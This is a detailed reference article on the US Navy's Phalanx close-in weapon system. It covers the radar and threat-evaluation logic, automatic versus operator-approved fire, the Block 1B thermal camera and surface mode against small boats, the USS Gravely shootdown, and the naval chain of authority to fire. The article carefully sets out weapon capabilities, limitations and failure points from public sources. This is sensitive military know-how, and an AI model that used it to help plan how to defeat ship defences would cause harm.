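# Operator-controlled surface and counter-drone modes of the Phalanx naval gun

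## How Phalanx defends a ship against missiles

Phalanx is a radar-guided naval gun that shoots down anti-ship missiles in the last few kilometres of their flight. The US Navy calls it the Mk 15 close-in weapon system (CIWS). Each mount carries a six-barrelled 20 mm gun, a search radar, a tracking radar and the electronics that connect them. Once the crew puts it in automatic mode, Phalanx can detect a missile, classify it as a threat, open fire and cease fire without any human decision about that missile.

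The Navy first installed the gun in 1980, aboard the aircraft carrier USS Coral Sea. In 1999 it began fitting Block 1B, a version that added an infrared camera and a mode for an operator to engage small boats, helicopters, slow aircraft and drones. Unlike missiles, boats and helicopters usually have people aboard, so the old reasons for accepting automatic fire may no longer hold. This depends partly on what the gun could already shoot at before the upgrade, and who controlled it.

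A close-in weapon system is a warship's last defence against threats that get past its longer-range missiles and decoys. Some fire shells, some fire short-range missiles, and a few do both. In the Navy article *Close-in Weapons Systems*, Kunstmann (2025) says these systems are meant to respond automatically, faster than humans can react, to threats seconds from impact.

The need for a defence against anti-ship missiles became obvious on 21 October 1967, when Egyptian missile boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with Soviet-designed Styx missiles. Until then, according to a 2009 essay on the naval reference site NavWeaps, fleets had planned their air defence around crewed aircraft. They had little to stop a small, fast, low-flying missile, which even a minor navy could now afford. The US Navy worked on both a missile and a gun in response, and the gun became Phalanx. Ships still face anti-ship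 missiles. Bahtic (2026) reported in *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East* that the destroyer USS Spruance destroyed four anti-ship cruise missiles and twelve drones during a 2026 deployment to the region. A destroyer relies on longer-ranged weapons for most of this defence and uses Phalanx against missiles they miss.

The designers made the gun independent of the rest of the ship except for electric power, cooling water and a signal giving the ship's heading, so the Navy could bolt it onto supply vessels that had no combat system. This independence is one source of confusion about the word "autonomous". The National Research Council's *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) calls the original Phalanx "completely autonomous" to distinguish it from later versions that exchange data with the ship's other systems. A mount that is autonomous in this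 sense can still have a person controlling when it fires.

### From search to cease fire

*Phalanx CIWS For Defense Against Rockets, Artillery, and Mortars*, a presentation by the gun's maker, Raytheon (Martin, 2007), divides an anti-air engagement into six steps: search, assign, track, recommend fire, gun fire and kill assessment. Threat evaluation comes early, before the gun commits to a target, and cease fire comes at the end.

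The search radar turns 90 times a minute, so it sweeps each bearing about every two-thirds of a second. Clutter is a bigger problem for it than range. Clutter means unwanted echoes from waves, rain and land, which can be far stronger than the echo from a small missile. Rzemien and Roulette, engineers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which advised the Navy on this radar, explained the solution in *Coherent Data Collection Efforts in Support of Phalanx* (1997). The phase of a clutter echo stays nearly constant from one pulse to the next, while the Doppler effect shifts the phase of an echo from a moving object. By filtering on that difference, the processor can pick out a target whose echo is thousands of times weaker than the background.

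The filter is imperfect, and in trials at sea, waves and nearby land produced more false detections than the designers' models had predicted. On one ship in the Arabian Gulf, the two Phalanx mounts interfered with each other's radars and filled the display with false contacts. The laboratory traced the fault and fixed it by changing the timing of the pulses. A false detection does not by itself fire the gun, because a contact must first pass through several more steps.

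The Phalanx computer builds a track for each contact, tests the track against a set of rules and ranks the contacts that pass, handling up to six threats at a time. The mount then turns towards the top-ranked threat, at about 115 degrees per second in later versions.

The second radar locks onto that target and tracks it accurately enough to aim the gun. The computer calculates where the target will be when the rounds arrive.

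The gun fires 3,000 or 4,500 rounds a minute, depending on version and setting. Each anti-missile round is a dart of tungsten (formerly depleted uranium) in a plastic sleeve that drops away after the round leaves the muzzle. The dart contains no explosive, so it must hit the missile to damage it.

The tracking radar measures both the target and the stream of outgoing rounds. The computer finds the angle by which the rounds are missing and moves the gun to correct it. Engineers call this closed-loop spotting, and it was the main technical novelty of the design. The correction has a built-in delay, because rounds leave the muzzle at about 1,113 metres per second and need at least 1.3 seconds to travel 1,490 metres, a commonly published figure for the gun's maximum effective range. At the higher rate of fire, about 100 rounds are in the air before the first one gets there. The correction is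 therefore unlikely to explain why, according to NavWeaps, the third round is usually on target, since that round leaves within a twentieth of a second of the first. The National Research Council says the gun scatters its rounds on purpose to allow for errors in pointing.

**Kill assessment and cease fire.** According to NavWeaps, the computer counts a target as killed when the target vanishes from the radar or abruptly changes speed and direction as its airframe breaks up. The gun then stops firing, and the mount turns to the next threat or goes back to searching. The National Research Council rates the gun's effectiveness as low inside half a kilometre, where only detonating the warhead works, presumably because the wreckage of a broken missile would still hit the ship. A full magazine of 1,550 rounds lasts only about 21 seconds at the higher rate of fire, and from 1988 the Block 1 version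 saved rounds by matching the length of each burst to the type of target.

The distances involved are uncertain. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reference page *MK 15 Phalanx Close-In Weapons System (CIWS)* lists the gun's range as classified, and unofficial figures disagree. The table compares figures from the NavWeaps essay, a separate data page on the same site titled *Description for Phalanx*, and the naval-history blog Naval Gazing.

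| Step | NavWeaps essay | NavWeaps data page | Naval Gazing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search radar detects the target | about 18.5 km | no figure | about 5.5 km |
| Computer sets priorities or tracking radar locks on | about 9 km | about 9.1 km | about 4.2 km |
| Gun opens fire | about 3.7 km | about 3.6 km | about 1.8 km |

The two sources may differ partly because they describe different versions of the gun. The data page gives figures for Block 1, while the blog's magazine size and rate of fire match the original Block 0. That would not explain why the data page lists an opening range more than twice the gun's maximum effective range. The early rounds may serve mainly to help the radar correct the gun's aim, but no official source confirms this. The figures are reliable only to an order of magnitude.

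### The tests a contact must pass

*Fire Controlman, Volume 2* (NETPDTC, 2003), the Navy's textbook for the technicians who run and repair such weapons, says only that Phalanx "evaluates for threat" when picking targets. The NavWeaps essay gives three tests for picking them.

- The contact must be closing on the ship. The computer discards anything whose range is increasing.
- The contact must be able to reach the ship. It need not be heading straight for it. The computer uses heading and speed to work out whether the contact could still turn and hit.
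- The contact's speed must lie between a minimum and a maximum. The operator can adjust both limits.

The essay is weaker evidence than an official manual would be. Its author is a Navy veteran, but the service it recalls dates from 1967, before Phalanx existed, and it cites no document for the tests. Other sources support parts of the list. Martin describes the land-based version, which protects bases from rockets and mortar shells, as engaging targets in flight "That Can Intercept Defended Area", which is equivalent to the test of reach. The speed limits fit the Navy's habit of describing the automatic targets as missiles and *high-speed* aircraft, and its later decision to build a separate mode for slow targets. The three tests seem a fair outline of the logic, though probably not a complete one. For instance, the search radar can also estimate a target's elevation, and Rzemien and Roulette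 note that threat evaluation can use this.

All three tests concern motion. None of them establishes what the object is, who owns it or whether anyone is inside.

Militaries normally identify friendly aircraft with identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio exchange in which an aircraft's transponder answers a coded challenge. Phalanx does not use IFF, according to NavWeaps, and official and company documents suggest the same. NETPDTC lists IFF as a separate input to the Ship Self-Defense System, a network that links the sensors and weapons of some ships and combines IFF replies with radar tracks. Martin's diagram of the land-based version shows an IFF radar as an optional extra, outside the gun. A ship may therefore have IFF information about an aircraft, but the mount working alone does not. A friendly jet flying fast and low towards the ship could in principle pass every test that a missile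 passes, so its protection depends on the crew's control over the gun, including the choice of mode.

### Automatic and manual mode

NETPDTC describes two primary modes. In automatic mode the computer identifies threats and engages them through to the kill without the operator, who can break off an engagement with an override. In manual mode the computer does everything up to firing, then displays a "recommend fire" signal. The operator then fires the gun from a panel in the combat information centre, where officers direct the ship's weapons, or from a second panel nearer the mount.

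The modes therefore differ at only one step of the sequence. Manual mode is a form of *operator approval*, in which the weapon fires at a target only after a person has decided to fire at it. Writers on autonomous weapons often call this having a human "in the loop". Automatic mode is a form of *operator supervision*, or a human "on the loop", in which the weapon fires unless a person stops it. The value of this supervision depends on how long the person has to step in. NETPDTC says that less than a minute passes between a ship first detecting a cruise missile and engaging it.

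In manual mode, the computer searches for targets, evaluates them and chooses one to recommend. The operator can approve the recommendation or withhold fire, but does not pick the target. Before Block 1B, the mount had no camera to view it. On ships with the Ship Self-Defense System, that system operates one level above Phalanx and can likewise either recommend an engagement to its operators or fire the ship's weapons automatically.

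Operator approval predates Block 1B. The training text *Close-In Weapons Subsystem* covers an earlier model, the Mk 15 Mod 1, and describes both an automatic and a manual anti-air mode, but does not mention a camera or a surface mode. NavWeaps reports that a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx was in manual control when it mistakenly shot down an American aircraft in 1996. The Navy textbook's date cannot prove the point, since its first edition appeared in October 2000, a year after the first Block 1B installation. Block 1B changed the information available to the operator and the operator's part in choosing the target.

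Phalanx's targets included crewed aircraft before Block 1B. According to the Navy textbook, Phalanx automatically engages anti-ship missiles and "high-speed, low-level aircraft". The text on the Mod 1 also describes the gun destroying missiles or aircraft that get through the ship's outer defences. The current public fact sheet, the US Navy's *MK 15* (2021), still includes fast aircraft among the targets that Phalanx engages automatically. It lists small surface craft, helicopters and drones separately, as threats that the added camera allows the gun to counter.

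A fast jet attacking a ship at low level in the 1980s would almost always have had a crew. This weakens any argument that automatic fire was acceptable because Phalanx shot only at munitions, which was never quite true of the design. A narrower argument may still work, because an aircraft that flies at a warship fast, low and on a course that could hit it is behaving like a missile and leaves the ship's crew about as little time to respond. That argument rests on the target's speed and behaviour rather than on the absence of people aboard.

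### USS Gravely

The best-known recent use of Phalanx in its original role was in the Red Sea. The Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement that controls much of Yemen, had been firing missiles and drones at merchant ships and warships there since late 2023. On 30 January 2024 they launched an anti-ship cruise missile, which the destroyer USS Gravely shot down without injury or damage, according to CENTCOM (2024), the US military command for the Middle East.

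CENTCOM's short statement did not name the weapon. Four US officials told CNN that the missile had come within a mile of the ship and that Gravely had used its Phalanx. The same report, published in Style Magazine as *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*, said American destroyers had stopped earlier Houthi missiles at eight miles or more. Lendon's follow-up for CNN, *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*, described this as the gun's first use in the conflict. A senior defence official then confirmed the account to Navy Times, according to *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (Ziezulewicz, 2024). The official would not explain why the ship had used the gun instead of its longer-ranged weapons, but rejected the idea that Houthi attacks had become more sophisticated.

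The Maritime Executive's *Houthi Missile Got Within a Mile of a U.S. Navy Destroyer* (2024) pointed out that CENTCOM also did not say whether the missile had been aimed at Gravely. If the three tests are right, the intended target would have made little difference to Phalanx, because a contact only has to be capable of reaching the ship.

The gun's mode during the shootdown is unknown. The official statement does not include it, and press descriptions of Phalanx as an "automated" gun do not settle the question, because they fit the design whichever setting the crew had chosen. The computer may have opened fire by itself, or an operator may have had a few seconds to act on a "recommend fire" signal. The shootdown is good evidence that Phalanx can stop a cruise missile in combat at very short range, but it cannot be counted as a case of fully automatic fire.

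## What the Block 1B upgrade changed

Most of the parts Block 1B added help against both missiles and boats, so the upgrade improved the automatic mode as well as giving the operator a new job.

### Why the Navy wanted a gun for boats

After the Cold War, the US Navy shifted its planning from battles on the open ocean to operations near hostile coasts. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, described this shift in *Defense Acquisitions* (2000) and was mainly concerned about the spread of anti-ship missiles. But coastal areas are also full of fishing boats, ferries, helicopters and light aircraft, and an attacker can hide among them or use one as a weapon.

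The automatic mode is poorly suited to slow targets such as boats. A subsonic missile flies at up to about 330 metres per second, while a boat doing 30 knots covers about 15. The search radar relies on Doppler shift, which is proportional to closing speed, so the boat's shift is about a twentieth of the missile's and much closer to that of the surrounding waves. An operator could lower the minimum speed the computer accepts, but a limit low enough for boats would also admit more false detections from waves and a lot of harmless traffic. This explanation is inferred from how the radar works and is not the Navy's stated reason, but it would account for the choice of a camera, which can see a target at any speed.

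Even with a better radar track, the crew would still not have known which boat to shoot. Far out at sea in wartime, a fast, low-flying object heading for a warship is very probably hostile. Near a port, most small boats that come close are harmless, so somebody has to look at each one to judge whether it is a threat.

Phalanx was one of several systems that the Navy adapted or bought for such targets in the late 1990s. In November 1998 the United States and Germany agreed to develop a version of the Rolling Airframe Missile, a short-range ship defence missile, that could also attack helicopters, aircraft and surface craft. According to GAO, this needed only new software. The Navy had also ordered a thermal camera for spotting floating mines, small craft and low-flying aircraft, with priority given to ships likely to go to the Persian Gulf. In April 1999 it moved $50.2 million, nearly all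 of the camera's future funding, to other programmes.

The Navy finished Block 1B's operational evaluation in August 1999, more than a year before the attack on USS Cole, so the upgrade was not a response to it. GAO had also described Block 1B's role against small, fast boats three months before the attack. On 12 October 2000, two al-Qaeda suicide bombers brought a small boat full of explosives alongside the destroyer while it was refuelling in Aden, Yemen, and killed 17 sailors. The attack probably made the upgrade easier to justify. It is less clear that a Block 1B gun would have saved the ship, because the crew did not recognise the boat as a threat until it exploded.

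### The camera and the control stations

The largest addition is a thermal camera on the side of the mount, with a stabiliser to keep the picture steady as the ship rolls. The camera detects heat, so it works in darkness and through smoke and light fog. Video tracking software locks on to an object in the picture and keeps the mount pointed at it.

Leonardo DRS's product page *Phalanx Thermal Imager (PTI)* gives figures that can be used to estimate what an operator can see. The picture is 640 pixels wide, and the narrow field of view covers 2 degrees. At 1,490 metres, the gun's published maximum effective range, the picture spans about 52 metres and each pixel covers about 8 centimetres. A ten-metre boat would be about 120 pixels long, and a person facing the camera about six pixels wide. At five kilometres, the boat would be fewer than 40 pixels long and the person about two pixels wide.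 These are best cases because haze, spray and vibration blur the picture, and the camera fitted in 1999 may have been a different model. The estimates suggest that an operator can tell a boat from a helicopter well beyond the gun's range, but may struggle to see what the people aboard are doing. A flag or painted markings may also be hard to make out, since a thermal picture shows differences in heat rather than colour.

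The camera also helps against missiles. It measures a target's direction more accurately than the radar does, and the fire-control computer uses those angles to aim. Radar has particular trouble measuring the height of a missile flying just above the sea, because some of the echo bounces off the water. The camera cannot measure distance, so the computer presumably still takes the range from the tracking radar. *Phalanx Close-In Weapon System (CIWS)* (2024), published by the gun's maker, General Dynamics Ordnance and Tactical Systems, credits the camera with "a significant improvement" in the range at which Phalanx can engage missiles. The Navy told GAO that its models had understated the need for infrared sensors to detect missiles when weather or enemy action degraded the radar.

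Phalanx crews already had two control panels before the Block 1B upgrade. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Navy taps RTX Raytheon to upgrade radar-guided MK 15 Phalanx* reports that the Block 1B control stations let operators track and identify targets visually before engaging them. Navies buy the stations with the gun conversion. Defense Industry Daily's contract log, *Phalanx CIWS*, reports that Australia's 2014 request covered upgrading up to 12 mounts and included 11 remote and 11 local control stations.

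The infrared camera's picture matters more for human control than any other part of the upgrade because it is the only addition that shows the operator what a target is. The radars show only the target's position and movement.

### Barrels, ammunition and rate of fire

The original Phalanx used the barrels of an aircraft gun, which suited short bursts but wore out and scattered rounds more widely with use. The Block 1B barrels are 18 inches (46 cm) longer and much thicker, with a brace and a restraint at the muzzle to hold them steady. They last longer and produce a tighter pattern of rounds, which helps against a small boat as much as against a missile.

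The new round, the Mk 244, has a tungsten dart about 50% heavier than the old one. Al Steichen of Raytheon said in *Navy Overhauls Phalanx Ship Defense Weapon* (2013) that the round's specific purpose was to penetrate anti-ship cruise missiles. According to NavWeaps, the heavier dart also caused jams because it moved the round's centre of gravity. Rounds could sit wrongly in the feed system, where a sprocket wheel trapped and dented the cartridge case.

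Like the old round, the Mk 244 carries no explosive. It does damage by piercing a boat's hull, its engine or the people aboard. The land-based Phalanx uses explosive rounds that destroy themselves if they miss, so that they do not fall on people nearby. The naval rounds lack this feature, so any that miss keep going, which matters more in a crowded strait than on the open ocean.

Phalanx fires more slowly at the new targets. The US Navy lists a rate of 4,500 rounds a minute for missiles and aircraft and 3,000 for what it calls asymmetric threats, chiefly small boats, helicopters and drones. It does not explain the difference, but saving ammunition is a likely reason, since a full magazine lasts about ten seconds longer at the lower rate. A boat also stays in range for much longer than a missile, so it is less important to fire as many rounds as possible within a second or two.

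The Block 1B mount can also point further down, to 25 degrees below the horizontal, compared with 20 for Block 1 and 10 for the original gun, according to NavWeaps. If the gun is mounted 15 metres above the water, the nearest point on the water it can hit is therefore about 32 metres away, instead of 41 or 85. A boat right alongside, as at Aden, would still be below its line of fire.

### From two frigates to the whole fleet

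Sources differ on which ship had Block 1B first. The Navy held the operational evaluation on the frigate USS Underwood and a special test ship in 1999, and its fact sheet treats Underwood as the first installation. NavWeaps counts the frigate USS Taylor, in September 2000, as the first ship to carry the upgrade operationally.

The Block 1B upgrade went to frigates first because they were badly protected. In 1998 the Navy rated their self-defence as low against current and expected missiles, and Block 1B was the only new weapon it planned to give them. Still, the Navy intended to convert only the 12 frigates with improved radars.

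In 1992 the head of the Navy decided that new destroyers would carry the Evolved Sea Sparrow, a longer-ranged missile, instead of Phalanx. Because the missile was delayed, some of those destroyers were due to receive Phalanx temporarily. Defense Industry Daily reports that by 2012, however, the Navy was ordering two Block 1B guns for a destroyer not yet in service. The gun's new usefulness against boats may be part of the reason.

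The Navy then decided to convert every remaining gun to Block 1B. Its spokesman, Kurt Larson, said in 2013 that each conversion cost about $4.5 million on average and that the Navy aimed to finish in fiscal 2015. A further radar upgrade, Baseline 2, cost $931,000 per gun and was due across the fleet by fiscal 2019. DSIAC's *Up Close and Personal* (2018) quotes a Raytheon director who still expected the Navy to meet that date.

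The work seems to have run a little late, judging by Navy spending. According to HigherGov's *CIWS Mods*, a commercial summary of Navy budget data, the budget line for modifying Phalanx and related missile-firing systems totaled about $490 million between 2014 and 2021. It peaked at $107 million in 2015, was still $41 million in 2021, and fell to $6 million in 2022. This pattern fits large fleet-wide conversions ending around 2021, though the Navy may have paid for some kits before installing them.

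Allied navies followed at different times. South Korea received its first Block 1B in 2011, for a new frigate. That year Britain asked to buy 20 kits to convert older guns to Block 1B and 16 to upgrade the radars of existing Block 1B guns. In 2018 Japan sought 24 Baseline 2 kits, and Britain sought another 50 in a package worth $75 million, according to Shephard Media's *UK requests Phalanx upgrade kits*. Some of these figures come from US notices of possible sales, so the final orders may have been smaller.

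### Did surface mode come with Baseline 2?

Several accounts attribute surface mode to Baseline 2, the later radar upgrade. Steichen said in 2013 that Baseline 2 provided "surface mode" and an ability to address surface threats "which we have not had before". Defense Industry Daily describes surface mode as a software upgrade within Baseline 2. Army Recognition's *US Navy sets course for sustained fleet protection with Phalanx CIWS* also credits Baseline 2 with the infrared camera.

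The earlier records contradict this. Drawing on Navy documents and interviews, GAO wrote in July 2000 that Block 1B "allows engagement of small, high-speed, maneuvering surface craft and low, slow aircraft". According to a US Navy fact sheet archived in 2004, Block 1B has a "man-in-the-loop" system for use against small surface craft, helicopters, small aircraft and floating mines. A General Dynamics Ordnance and Tactical Systems text approved for release in 2003 uses the name "Block 1B Surface Mode configuration". Larson, speaking for the Navy in the same 2013 article as Steichen, also attributed the defence against boats to Block 1B. He listed better detection, higher reliability and less maintenance for Baseline 2.

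Surface mode therefore arrived with Block 1B. Baseline 2 replaced ageing analogue parts of the radar with digital ones. According to HigherGov, this made the radar more sensitive and widened its Doppler coverage for tracking both missiles and asymmetric threats. Steichen may have meant that the radar became better at handling targets near the water. If so, Baseline 2 improved a mode that operators had already been able to use against boats for more than a decade.

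### Current contracts and planned changes

In September 2025 the Navy gave Raytheon a $205.1 million order for work due to finish by January 2029. The company's announcement, which appeared in Seapower as *RTX's Raytheon Awarded $205 Million Contract for Continued Production of the Phalanx* (2025), describes continued production along with upgrades, conversions and overhauls. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *RTX Raytheon to upgrade shipboard air defense gun with infrared sensors* (2025) presents the order as a project to add infrared sensors, which is less accurate because the infrared camera has been part of Block 1B from the start. The order also resembles an earlier one for $159.9 million, under which work runs until October 2027.

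The budget for modifications is much smaller than the large contracts. The Department of War's *Procurement Programs (P-1)* (2026), the Pentagon's list of planned purchases, shows $8.1 million for 2026 and a request for $7.9 million for 2027. The contracts can exceed this budget because they also draw on other accounts. The official notice of the earlier order, *CIWS FY24-25 Production Award*, shows about $61 million coming from the Navy's operations and maintenance budget.

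The 2026 list gives no details of the modifications, but HigherGov summarises the Navy's plans from the previous year's request. They include an electric drive for the gun, to replace the compressed-air system and control the rate of fire more precisely, and a redesigned ammunition feed that jams less often. Phalanx has long had reliability problems. In 1999 its various versions were available between 68 and 81 per cent of the time, against a Navy standard of 80 per cent. NavWeaps applies some of these figures to Block 1B, but those figures are for Block 1, and GAO gives none for Block 1B.

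Neither modification changes who decides to fire. The planned change closest to the operator was a redesign of both control stations, which the Navy included in *Ship Self Def (Engage: Hard Kill)* (2018), its budget plan for short-range ship defences. The Navy postponed the redesign in 2019, and that year's edition of the plan included no money for that development project after 2020.

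## How an operator engages a small boat

The Navy does not appear to have published a step-by-step procedure for surface mode, but its training material, the makers' descriptions of the equipment and crews' use of a similar camera on larger guns give a fair idea of the steps.

Suppose a destroyer is passing through a busy strait when a ten-metre boat leaves a group of fishing vessels five kilometres away and heads for the ship at 30 knots. The table compares how the crew would respond with how the gun engages a missile automatically. "Probably" marks an inference from how the equipment works.

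| Step | Missile in automatic mode | Boat in surface mode | How the boat engagement can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| First contact | Machine: the search radar detects the missile | Usually people: a radar operator or lookout reports the boat | Nobody notices the boat among the other traffic |
| Turning the mount | Machine | Machine, towards a bearing from a person or another sensor | The bearing is wrong, or the ship's structure blocks the view |
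| Choosing the target | Machine, before the mount turns: the computer tests and ranks contacts | Operator, from the camera picture | The operator picks the wrong boat |
| Tracking | Machine: tracking radar | Machine: video tracker, once the operator has locked it on | The tracker loses the boat or jumps to another |
| Identification | None beyond the tests of motion | Operator and officers | A harmless boat looks hostile, or a hostile one looks harmless |
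| Permission | Command gives it in advance by choosing automatic mode | Captain or tactical action officer, for this boat | The order comes too late |
| Opening fire | Machine | Operator | The operator hesitates, or the gun jams |
| Aiming | Machine | Machine | The boat turns while the rounds are in the air |
| Judging the effect | Machine | Probably the operator | The boat keeps coming despite hits |
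| Ceasing fire | Machine, unless the operator overrides it sooner | Probably the operator | Rounds already in the air still land |

### Finding the boat

The operator needs to know where to look, because the thermal camera's widest view covers only 6 degrees, according to Leonardo DRS. A full sweep of the horizon would take 60 pictures side by side. At five kilometres, each picture spans about 520 metres of sea.

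According to the U.S. Navy's *Division Officer Training*, a course for junior officers, the surface search radar operator tracks and reports every surface contact and warns when one is dangerously close and still approaching. Lookouts report over a separate telephone circuit. Some ships also carry the AN/SPQ-9B, a radar that automatically tracks low-flying missiles and surface contacts at the same time, according to the U.S. Navy's *AN/SPQ-9B Radar Set* (2021). Phalanx may find some boats by itself, since Warrior Maven's *Navy CIWS Can Now Hit Surface Small Boats* says the Baseline 2 radar can detect and track them.

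The clearest public description of how a crew passes a contact from radar to camera is for a different gun sight, the Mk 20, which has cameras and a laser rangefinder and aims the five-inch guns of American destroyers and cruisers. Its maker, L3Harris, described a typical engagement in The War Zone's *U.S. Warships Have This Seldom Discussed But Very Powerful Optical Targeting System*. The ship's radar detects a suspicious boat in a busy sea lane, and the Mk 20 turns to that bearing and tracks the boat. The crew studies the picture, measures the range with the laser and fires, then checks the damage with the camera. In crowded water, the crew sometimes finds the boat with the camera first because the radar operator cannot tell the contacts apart. Phalanx crews probably work in much the same order, but without the laser.

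Initial detection is hardest where small boats are most dangerous. Tiwari (2008), in *Small Boat and Swarm Defense*, drew on service aboard a destroyer to describe passages through narrow straits. Land may lie less than five nautical miles away on either side and cause false echoes on the surface radar, while ferries, fishing boats and pleasure craft move in every direction.

Once the mount has a bearing, it turns automatically, and a half turn takes about 1.6 seconds. Getting the right bearing to the operator will usually take longer. If the ship's structure blocks the line of fire, the ship may have to turn too, but Tiwari notes that a warship in a narrow channel can make only small changes of course.

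The camera moves with the mount, so an operator has to turn the gun towards a boat to look at it. A crew with a Mk 20 can inspect a boat without moving the gun. People in the boat may take the gun's movement as a threat, but a Phalanx that turns towards something is not necessarily about to fire. The War Zone's *Sailors Talk To Phalanx CIWS As It Targets A 737* describes a video in which sailors laugh and tell the mount "no" as it follows an airliner over an amphibious ship and then lowers its barrels.

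### Choosing and judging the target

RGB Spectrum, which supplies a display processor for the control station, describes a single screen that combines the infrared and radar pictures, a range table and weapon status. The processor can also overlay data on the infrared picture. The company confuses Phalanx with SeaRAM, a related mount that fires missiles instead of shells, in its description, so the Phalanx console may not show all of these items.

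The operator chooses the target by finding the boat on this screen and locking the video tracker on to it. In manual mode, the computer chooses the target. The Navy has used the name "surface mode" similarly for an older gun system. The U.S. Navy's *Gunnery Officer* describes operators designating boats and low-flying aircraft, after which the system calculates where to aim and updates the aim point as either side manoeuvres.

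The video tracker can lose its lock even when the operator has chosen the right boat. It follows a pattern in the picture, so it may lose the boat behind a wave or jump to another boat that crosses in front. The mount will keep pointing at whatever the tracker is following, so the operator has to notice the mistake.

The operator must then judge what the boat is and what the people aboard intend. L3Harris describes crews using the Mk 20's images to verify "hostile intent", but an image can show at most a weapon, a course or behavior. Tiwari explains that crews normally look for a fast approach, erratic movement and closeness to the ship, and that harmless boats in a crowded strait show all of these signs.

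Much of the evidence therefore has to come from outside the Phalanx console. Rules of engagement, a military's orders on when its units may use force, usually set distances at which the crew should question and then warn an approaching boat. But many small boats have no radio to receive the question, and radio messages can mislead. When suspected Iranian boats harassed three American warships in the Strait of Hormuz in January 2008, the warships' crews heard radio threats that may have come from a transmitter on shore.

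According to StrategyPage's *Phalanx Gets Sharp Eyes* (2008), the Navy developed a video camera with night vision and an 18:1 zoom for using Phalanx against small boats, apparently to get a better picture than the thermal camera alone could give. Such a camera could show lettering or a flag that a thermal picture misses, at least by day.

### Who gives the order to fire

The captain holds the authority to fire but usually delegates it to the tactical action officer, who directs the ship's fighting from the combat information centre. According to the U.S. Navy, the captain appoints this officer in writing and usually grants them "weapons release authority". The weapons coordinator, another officer or senior sailor, passes the firing order to the gun team by voice or electronically, and the console operator carries it out. The operator can still hold fire on seeing that the boat has turned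 away, but does not normally decide alone to attack.

The operator may be junior. *USS Rafael Peralta (DDG 115) CIWS PACFIRE* (Arcia, 2025) shows a petty officer third class, the lowest petty officer rank, running the local control station of a destroyer's Phalanx during a calibration firing. Another picture from the same event, with the same title (DVIDS, 2025), shows a chief petty officer talking to the operator at the remote station.

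The same division of labour appears in the U.S. Navy's (2025) job standards for fire controlmen, the sailors who run these weapons. A petty officer third class may engage an air target and recommend how to classify it. A petty officer first class, two grades higher, classifies the contact and coordinates the engagement. These standards are for air defence, but a crew probably divides the work similarly against a boat.

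During peacetime steaming, a watch officer runs the combat information centre. The tactical action officer takes charge in wartime or when the crew goes to battle stations. The Navy's training sheet does not give the watch officer authority to release weapons, so if a boat attacked while no tactical action officer was on duty, the order to fire would presumably have to come from the captain.

Under *The Commanding Officer*, a chapter of U.S. Navy Regulations, delegating authority does not reduce the captain's responsibility for the safety of the ship. The captain also has a duty to take "all necessary and appropriate action" in its defence.

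The gun also has to be ready when the order comes. A Navy course for commanding officers, which draws on guidance that appears to date from 1994, describes three "weapon postures" intended to prevent accidental firing. The strictest, Weapon Posture 3, applies in home port and in local waters off the United States. The captain keeps the firing devices and the crew locks up the ammunition. Making the weapons ready again may take several hours, so a Phalanx in this posture would be useless against a boat that attacked without warning.

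At the other end of the scale, in the U.S. Navy's *Weapon Posture 1*, the firing devices are in place and the fire-control system may track and engage automatically "at command discretion". Even then, the crew must take further action before any weapon can fire. According to the U.S. Navy's *Weapon Postures & ROE*, the postures do not limit the captain's right of self-defence, but they may make the ship harder to defend. The captain is therefore expected to raise readiness when necessary and keep the next commander up informed.

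People authorise engagements in both automatic and surface mode, but at different times. A captain who allows automatic mode approves in advance firing on any contact that passes the computer's tests. In surface mode, an officer can approve firing on a particular boat after someone has looked at it.

### Opening fire and stopping

Once the operator opens fire, the fire-control computer aims the gun. Rounds take at least 1.3 seconds to reach a boat at the gun's maximum effective range. In that time, a boat crossing at 30 knots moves about 20 metres, or twice its own length. Martin lists 80-knot boats among the targets Raytheon had used to test Phalanx, and these would move about 55 metres. The computer has to calculate continuously how far ahead of the boat to aim while both vessels move and the ship rolls, which an operator aiming by eye would do much less accurately.

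It is unclear from the makers' public descriptions whether the radar also corrects the aim by following the outgoing rounds, as it does against missiles. Echoes from waves may make the rounds harder to follow near the surface. The descriptions also do not cover whether the operator can aim to one side to fire a warning burst.

The automatic test for a kill, which checks whether the target has vanished or suddenly changed course, also works poorly for small boats. A boat may stay afloat and visible after its engine is dead, or may keep going with dozens of holes in it.

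Tiwari recalls an incident that suggests an operator may not be able to judge damage from hits alone. After rescuing two men from a burning sport-fishing boat, the crew of Tiwari's destroyer tried to sink the wreck with a 25 mm gun and heavy machine guns. The boat took numerous direct hits but showed no sign of sinking, and the captain stopped the firing to save ammunition. Phalanx fires different rounds, but its solid darts also make holes rather than explode. An operator would probably have to watch for a loss of speed, a change of course or people abandoning the boat.

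When the operator stops firing, the rounds already in the air keep going. At 3,000 rounds a minute, a long burst at maximum effective range has roughly 65 rounds in the air at any moment.

### Can surface mode fire without an operator's decision?

Phalanx probably does not engage small boats automatically. In one sentence of its 2004 fact sheet, the U.S. Navy wrote that Phalanx "automatically detects, tracks and engages" missiles and aircraft, while Block 1B's "man-in-the-loop system" deals with boats and the other slower threats. This contrast suggests that the gun treats the two groups differently. The Navy did not define "man-in-the-loop", however. It may mean that the software cannot fire at a boat until the operator acts, or only that crews are supposed to work this way.

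The phrase was gone by 2021. In its current fact sheet, the US Navy still uses "automatically" only for missiles and high-speed aircraft, so the change looks more like a wording edit than a change in how the gun is used.

Raytheon says the control stations "allow" operators to identify targets before engagement. This is weaker evidence, because it doesn't show that operators must do so before the gun will fire.

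Martin's 2007 presentation for Raytheon is the main reason to doubt that an operator must control fire at boats. It lists "Man-in-the-Loop, Autonomous or Integrated Operation" among the benefits of Block 1B. This seems to be a general list of ways to run the weapon, and Martin does not tie any of them to surface mode. The easiest interpretation is that each term belongs to a different use of the gun, with an operator for boats, autonomy for missiles, and integration when the ship's combat system directs the mount. However, the same phrase appears on a later slide about the land-based version, whose stated mission is defence against rockets and mortar shells, so "man-in-the-loop" cannot refer to boats there. The presentation leaves open the possibility of autonomous fire at boats but gives no real evidence for it.

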